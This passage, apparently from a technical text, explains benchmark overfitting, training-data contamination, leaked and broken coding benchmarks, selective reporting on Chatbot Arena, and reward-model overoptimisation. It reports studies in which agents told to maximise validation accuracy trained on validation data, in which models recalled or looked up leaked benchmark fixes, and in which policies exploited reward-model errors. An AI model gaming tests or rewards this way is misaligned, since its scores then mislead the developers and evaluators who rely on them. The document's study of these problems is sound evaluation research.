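Under the worst-case theory, a popular test set should soon become useless. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers for almost ten years on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers from the whole period on new versions of both test sets, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. The findings concern an older generation of image classifiers that people tuned by hand, but they remain the best-known check on the theory.

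Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| cudaconvnet, a weaker CIFAR-10 network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| AlexNet, an early ImageNet network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues attribute most of these drops to systematic differences between the old and new images, rather than to years of reusing the old test. They divide each drop into three parts: the *adaptivity gap*, caused by tuning to the old test; the *distribution gap*, caused by the differences between the images; and chance in the new sample. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about a point. To separate the two gaps, they compared classifiers with one another. If researchers had been tuning to the old test,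 the later, higher-scoring classifiers should have gained little on the new one. Instead, the ranking stayed almost the same, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

The new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues asked online workers to pick out images that belonged to a given category, and recorded how many workers picked each one. Their main ImageNet test matched the original as closely as they could manage on how often workers picked the images, and average accuracy fell by almost 12 points. When they instead used the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. Changing how they selected correctly labelled photographs therefore moved the scores by about 14 points.

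Harder images can by themselves produce a slope above 1, because differences between classifiers shrink as scores approach 100%. Recht and colleagues consider the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, more natural in a sense. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 classifier leads cudaconvnet by 0.94 units on both tests. So the later progress was real, but the slope of 1.7 doesn't show that it was larger on new images. Recht and colleagues also note that they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every classifier's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged.

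Competitions allow a cleaner comparison because organisers can randomly split one dataset into a part for the public leaderboard and a hidden part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data, scoring rule and model. However, Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and the final ranking rewards performance on the hidden data. Contestants therefore had less opportunity and less reason to optimise for the public score than researchers whose reputations depend on a public benchmark.

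A high public score does not always hold on the private leaderboard. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several competitions in which public and private scores diverged. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

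### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation is that researchers test similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When classifiers make the same mistakes, chance shifts their scores in the same direction, so testing a hundred similar ones is less likely to produce a fluke than testing a hundred unrelated ones. Even without this effect, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 classifiers to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, if researchers choose all the classifiers in advance. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. By contrast, any two of the random lists in the majority vote agree on only about half the items.

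Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may also effectively follow the Ladder without knowing it, if they use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that having many categories also helps limit overfitting. They expect that several such explanations together account for the results.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, proposed a more general account, based on how much one would have to say to describe a model. They imagine a referee who knows the field thoroughly but fell asleep when the test data were created, and so knows nothing that researchers have since learned from the test. The model's information content is the length of the description that this referee would need. There are at most 2^b descriptions of b bits, so the bound for fixed questions applies with 2^b in place of k:

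error ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The number of models that researchers actually tried doesn't appear in the formula. With 50,000 test items and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit description guarantees a score within 2.7 points of the truth.

The bound is useful only if the description is short relative to the number of test items. If the referee already has the 100 random lists from the earlier attack, 100 bits are enough to specify which ones to reverse. But on a test of 1,000 items, the bound for a 100-bit description allows an error of 19 points, so it doesn't rule out the 10 points that the attack gains.

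### Research agents and the compression test

People can't forget what they have learned from a test, so no human experiment can use Arora and Zhang's referee, but a developer can start a language-model agent afresh. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) used this to test the explanation directly. An *explorer* agent repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its score on a reused validation set, in some cases several hundred times. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fresh *reproducer* agent then received the prompt and the training data, but not the validation set, the explorer's code or its notes. All three agents were instances of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus.

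The eight tasks ranged from census data and image classification to training a small language model. The explorers set 41 new validation records. Reproducers given 32-token prompts came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of those cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short prompts left out necessary details. On the six tasks that Bertran and colleagues checked, reproducers with an empty prompt did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried information. One language-model recipe could be reproduced from a 16-token prompt but not from an 8-token one, which left out the batch size and some other settings. The explorers' scores on a held-out set they never saw stayed close to their validation scores.

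Bertran and colleagues also tested a one-bit version of the Ladder, in which the explorer received only whether each model had improved on its best so far. On all eight tasks, these explorers matched or slightly outperformed those given full scores. The one-bit version also guarantees a limit on the error in the scores of the explorer's own models. If there are at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six can occur in about 14 million patterns. For 5,000 validation items, the bound for fixed questions then gives an error of at most 4.7 points at the seventh improvement. A sharper calculation for the five classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the measured gaps were 0 to 1.9 points. By comparison, the majority-vote attack with 300 lists would inflate the score on a 5,000-item test by almost 8 points.

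If the explanation is right, compressing the strategy should remove gains that come from fitting the validation set. To check this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers that their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy and let them read the validation examples. For some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, to 200 images in the case of CIFAR-10. The explorers began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38, and at 6 of the other 64. The compression test thus detected every case of overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

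### Conditions on the reassurance

Those detection rates apply to gross overfitting. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, a 5% tolerance is 4.7 points, so the compression test could miss a gain of one or two points from repeated selection. Differences of that size often decide which system leads a benchmark. In a large reanalysis cited by Bertran and colleagues, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) found that overfitting while tuning a model's settings was common and usually mild, but that in some cases the tuned settings were worse than the defaults.

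Successful compression also gives a formal guarantee only for the reproducer's model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 32-token prompt, that guarantee allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 validation items and 6 points on 50,000. The bound is loose, as Bertran and colleagues accept, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas the prompts use a narrow technical shorthand. The held-out scores and the one-bit experiment are stronger evidence, though the experiment's guarantee fails if someone chooses the limits on submissions and improvements after seeing the results.

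Both methods assume that information about the validation set can reach the final model only through the prompt or the one-bit answers. This assumption fails if the language model memorised validation examples during its original training, because it could then use them without any feedback. Bertran and colleagues made the agents train their ImageNet models from scratch because pretrained image models might also have seen the validation pictures. They argue that the language model is unlikely to have memorised the examples, since the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers failed when the prompts became too short, but add that only newly collected data would address the concern more directly.

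The stress test changed both the instructions and the access to data, so it does not show whether an agent under pressure to maximise a score would overfit if it saw only the scores. The majority vote shows that an agent looking for a way to overfit can do so from scores alone. In the main experiments, the prompt told the explorers to try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric, and they settled on familiar recipes that another expert could follow from a line of shorthand. Such recipes have less room for details of particular test items than strategies that need a long description.

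## Test data in training and selective reporting

A language model's training data may contain the test questions, whereas a contestant who attacks a leaderboard learns about the test only through scores. Developers gather training text from the web, where most benchmarks and many of their answers are public. *Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their answers in training data. Suppose a model answers 60% of fresh questions correctly, and 95% of those it was trained on. If a fifth of the test questions were in its training data, its score will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, seven points above its accuracy on fresh questions.

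The leaked text need not be an exact copy. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) says that solution fragments, records of discussions and synthetic data can still point towards the right answer after a developer deletes the original questions. Developers can also train a model on new tasks in the test's format, such as thousands of murder mysteries before a murder-mystery test. The score then partly reflects practice with the format, even though no test question has leaked.

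### Searching the training data

Before training, developers usually delete text that shares a long string with a test item. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for its model GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. These filters take little compute, but they miss reworded items. If somebody turns an arithmetic problem about a woman buying shares into one about a man buying goats, the filter misses the match even though the calculation is the same.

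Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much gets through in Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They searched everything from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the text from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in all, as follows:

1. A program turned each passage and each test item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
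2. For each test item, the researchers retrieved the passages with the most similar embeddings.
3. A language model judged whether each passage set the same task, set a broader task that included it, or supplied the key idea.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates.

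| Filter, as described for | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so it had probably removed the copies that were easiest to find. The judging model made mistakes in both directions, and wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as non-duplicates. With 100 candidates per test item, errors at that rate could alone produce a false match for nearly every item, so the totals depend on a stronger model that rechecked the flagged pairs. Many duplicates are also coincidental. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and the matching passage is a general Python function that does this.

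Exact copies can also get through. Spiesberger and colleagues found that data from a late stage of Olmo 3's training contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

### Testing a model's memory

When the training data are secret, outsiders have to examine the model instead, for example by giving it the first half of a test item and seeing whether it continues word for word. Landgrebe and Smith describe a variation by Deng and colleagues, who hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it. This suggests the models had seen the questions before, because an examiner's wrong option is much harder to work out than the right answer.

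OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more persistent probe. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench that software engineers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 each problem and the fix that the project had adopted. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to elicit details from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code change for a task when given only its identifier.

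A questioner that knows the answer can reveal it in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model could reproduce. The probe therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the test, but not how much this raised their scores.

A model that cannot reproduce a test item may still have trained on it, since it could have learned from a paraphrase rather than the exact wording. Other detectors measure how confident a model is in a text, because models tend to be more confident in text they were trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks and tried to identify that half with ten detectors. For one model, the best detector ranked a trained question above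 an untrained one 89% of the time. Further training made all ten detectors less reliable, although the model still scored about five points higher on average than an uncontaminated equivalent. In another set-up, most detectors did no better than guessing, because the model had also become more confident on the untrained half. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable.

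### Newly written twins

Instead of searching the training data for leaked test questions, an evaluator can write a new test of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8k, a collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers produced the new problems without help from language models and matched them to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

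The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. Annotators asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8k problems, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both tests.

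Some later models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. On a test of that length, chance typically moves a score of 80% by only about 1.2 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The overfitted models had still learned arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new test but solved more than half of the problems.

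Such a gap doesn't show what caused it. Zhang and colleagues found that models which assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data, which may have taught it the reasoning without including the questions. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8k problems, yet these models showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its GSM8k score.

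A twin test also cannot reveal practice with a format, because the practice raises both scores.

### Leaked, invalid and saturated tests

By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8k. A test is *saturated* when nearly all models score close to the maximum. Its scores may still be accurate, but they can no longer rank the best systems. A saturated test needs a different remedy from one that has leaked or has marking errors.

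| Fault | Effect on scores | Would new tasks built the same way help? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked: training data contain tasks or answers | Too high for the models trained on them | Yes, until the new tasks leak |
| Invalid: the scoring rejects good work or accepts bad work | Too low or too high | No, the flaw is likely to return |
| Saturated: nearly all systems score close to the maximum | Differences are too small to rank systems | No, the tasks must be harder |

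SWE-bench Verified had leaked, and some of its problems were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had material faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to improve the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code, but the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

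The 59.4% figure applies to the hard problems OpenAI picked, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved fairly, no model could fairly score above 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the slowdown that prompted the audit may have come partly from the faulty tests.

The faults also made leaked information more useful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

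OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

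Meanwhile, leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. About another 25% had other faults, most of which make a task harder to pass. A model that passed every task outside that 25% would score only about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of the tasks within it too, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or recalling the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models looked up the original fix, and that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

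Both benchmarks take their tasks from the histories of real software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change. SWE-bench Pro replaced the leaked tasks but kept this method, and many of the same faults recurred. Landgrebe and Smith contrast its early scores of roughly 23% with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and attribute the difference partly to contamination and partly to Pro's harder tasks. Scores on Pro have since risen to 80.3%, which weakens that argument, but the new figure is also hard to interpret because so many of the tasks are broken.

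### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can also mislead with a clean and valid test if they take it repeatedly and publish only the best result. Much of the argument about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale gives a model with score a the following chance of beating one with score b:

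P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points thus means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names, with no obligation to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

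"The Leaderboard Illusion" gives two simulated figures for the advantage of testing several variants and publishing only the best score, about 100 points with ten variants and about 50 with 20. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. The two figures therefore imply quite different standard deviations, about 65 and 27 points. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible if the variants' scores differ only by luck. A score based on 3,000 evenly split votes has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high.

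Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, but a company allowed to withhold the lower score would still have ranked above four more models. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

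Arena argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. New votes remove the part of a lead that was due to luck, but not a real difference in how much visitors like two variants. Picking the favourite is a sensible way to choose a model if visitors' preferences are the target, but less so if the score is meant to represent general quality. It also makes comparisons between companies unfair if one chose from 27 variants and another submitted its only candidate. Willison complained that Arena avoided this point when it first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Arena maintains that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

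Users of Llama 4 could not be sure that the score belonged to the model they were using. In early April 2025, Meta's model Maverick reached second place on the site, which puzzled users who found it no better than models ranked below it. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports a likely explanation, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Votes for that version are weak evidence about the public one, however many there are. Singh and colleagues could not determine how much Meta gained from its 27 private tests because they had no access to the scores.

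### Teaching a skill and teaching a test

Developers can defend training a model on the kinds of task in a benchmark as ordinary teaching. Learner drivers practise the manoeuvres in the driving test, which is reasonable because drivers need them. A programming model should likewise be able to flatten a list, whether or not MBPP includes that exercise.

An evaluator can tell whether practice has taught a model a skill by checking which questions it improves on. Memorised answers help only on the leaked questions. Familiarity with the test also helps on new questions from the same benchmark, and a general skill should help on different tests of the same ability as well. Spiesberger and colleagues made these comparisons by further training Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half a benchmark's questions, then testing it on the original questions from both halves.

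| Benchmark and training items | Gain on the half used for training (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (long reasoning puzzles), copies or paraphrases | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic, copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP, copies | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP, paraphrases | 2 | 7 |

Most of these gains extended to unseen questions, so the models had not just memorised answers. A detector that compares the two halves would have missed the contamination on MuSR. But scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call *shallow generalisation*. They also mixed paraphrases into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally. This still raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in three models.

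The evidence that the gains were shallow is weaker than the evidence that they were large. The benchmark related to MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above guessing, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up in the score. The benchmark related to ZebraLogic was a set of science questions. Only MBPP had a close match, another collection of short programming problems. The researchers found no MuSR-like puzzles in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched, so the gain of 10 to 11 points shows what contamination at that rate could do, not what had happened to Olmo 3's own score.

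Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

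Whether such training is legitimate depends on what the developer claims for the score. A company that wants a model to write short Python functions has good reason to train it on them, and fresh exercises will show whether the training worked. If the company presents the score as evidence of general reasoning, it also needs to show gains on tests that require the same reasoning in a different format. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because one model may have had far more practice than another. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving each model the same practice material before the test.

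## Overoptimising a reward during training

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, a program scores each answer it writes, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can optimise the model for the score far more strongly than a team does by choosing the highest-scoring of a few dozen finished versions.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers estimate one from human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number r, to predict these choices. They generally assume the Bradley–Terry formula, as Chatbot Arena does, but with exp(r(b) − r(a)) in place of the power of 10. The formula then predicts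 that people will prefer an answer 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher than the other, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 points higher. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how developers then train the policy, which here is the language model that writes the answers:

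1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. A frozen copy of the starting policy supplies a penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from its original behaviour.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with a high net reward more likely, and the loop begins again.

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simpler method that leaves the policy unchanged. The developer generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

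The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, typically between answers of the kind that the starting policy writes. Its scores for other kinds of answer are extrapolations, and some are badly wrong. Training makes the kinds of answer it overrates, which might include very long ones, more common and the kinds it underrates rarer. The policy therefore drifts towards answers whose scores are too high, even if nothing in the system represents those scores as errors.

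### A large model in place of the human

To measure this drift with people, researchers would need fresh human judgements at many stages of many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

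As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the optimised policy and the starting one. For each answer, the calculation divides its probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the starting policy and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimised policy's answers, in units called nats, and is zero if the policy has not changed. If a model used to answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability and now answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

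For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the proportion of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its probability density is n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

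KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if no two answers ever tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. For example, if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, picking the best of 100 copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

### The two curves

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted two curves:

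- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy's size and training data. A score of zero is the starting policy's average, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

The table gives an example of best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.25. For simplicity, it sets the proxy score equal to d, although the score's rise in the experiments was only roughly linear.

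| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Up to d = 2, the answers keep improving, though by less than the proxy score indicates. Beyond that point, further optimisation makes them worse, and beyond d = 4 they are worse than the starting policy's. The peak is broad, since any n from about 6 to 22,000 keeps at least three-quarters of the best possible gain. The last row extends well beyond the evidence, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions only up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

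In reinforcement learning, the subtracted term grows with ln d instead of d, so the decline starts later. With the same a and b, the curve would peak at d = e³, or about 20. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. The same KL divergence can therefore represent different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

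Larger proxies had smaller values of b. In the example, halving b would move the peak to d = 4 and double its height. Proxies trained on more comparisons also did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat guessing. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in a mainly to regressional Goodhart and most of b to extremal Goodhart. The normal model of regressional Goodhart cannot explain the decline on its own, because in that model a higher proxy score always implies a higher expected true score.

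### What later work changed

These experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but the general pattern has held up in newer settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also described *direct alignment* methods, even though these train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the pattern across alignment methods and model sizes, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

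The effect of the policy's own size is less clear. In the 2022 experiments, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less because it started from a better position. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this comparison covered only two sizes. It also reports that under direct alignment a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In other work it cites, however, more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. These results come from different kinds of task and are not a sound basis for extrapolating to the largest current models.

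Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that the 2022 curves left open, namely how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, no policy can improve on the starting average by more than

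σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the proportion of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot be much better than it. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. At best, the policy can pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and its lead over the average grows as slowly as the best guesser's did, with the square root of a logarithm.

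If the law is right, the useful KL budget grows by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, each time the number of comparisons increases tenfold. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the second limit on the gain by about 38%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the √(ln M) curve. The results therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. The study still used a model in place of human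 judges, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

Their proof also suggests why true scores fall. If the proxy gave every answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, just as dividing by 1 + s corrects a noisy score, any policy's average proxy score would equal its expected true score. Optimising the proxy could not then lower the true score on average. True scores did fall in the experiments, which suggests that fitted reward models are overconfident about answers unlike those they were trained on.

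### Penalties and early stopping

In RLHF, developers typically maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the usual practice of applying this penalty at every token, based on how far the model being trained diverges from the frozen starting model.

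In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found little benefit in the KL penalty beyond stopping training sooner. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

Whether developers use a penalty or stop early, they must decide how far the policy should move. They cannot use the proxy score to decide, because it keeps rising after the policy's actual quality peaks. They can instead save versions of the policy during training and ask people to judge each version's answers. If they release the version people liked best, they need a new round of judgements for an unbiased estimate of its quality, because they used the first round to select it. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of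 comparisons cannot replace these judgements. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers already distinguish this accuracy from the performance of the policy that the reward model trains.

When the reward has heavy-tailed errors, even a very small KL divergence may not protect the true score. Suppose the starting policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least about 10, since it scores more than t about 10/t of the time. The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) × ln(10t²), which is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. The same increase in reward therefore requires less divergence when the answers are more extreme. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, the KL divergence for t = 1,000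 would be about 5,000 nats.

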